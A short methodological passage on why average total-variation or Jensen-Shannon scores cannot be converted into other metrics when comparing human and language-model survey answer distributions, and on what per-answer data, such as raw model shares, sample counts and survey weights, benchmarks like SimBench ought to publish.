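An average TV or JS can't be converted into forward KL or a count of missing answers, because models with the same average may have omitted different numbers of answers. To apply another metric, a reader needs the human and model shares for every answer to every question. Łajewska and colleagues printed these shares for six of the more than 300 questions they used, but left out the wording of the answers, so it is hard to tell whether a missing answer was an opinion or a refusal. Chen and colleagues released their code and data, which should make a fuller comparison possible.

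The published data should include the model's shares before any floor or rounding, with the number of samples behind them, and the human shares with the number of respondents and any survey weights. For SimBench this would be 13,510 question-and-group pairs per model, most with fewer than ten answers each, which is a small file by machine learning standards.
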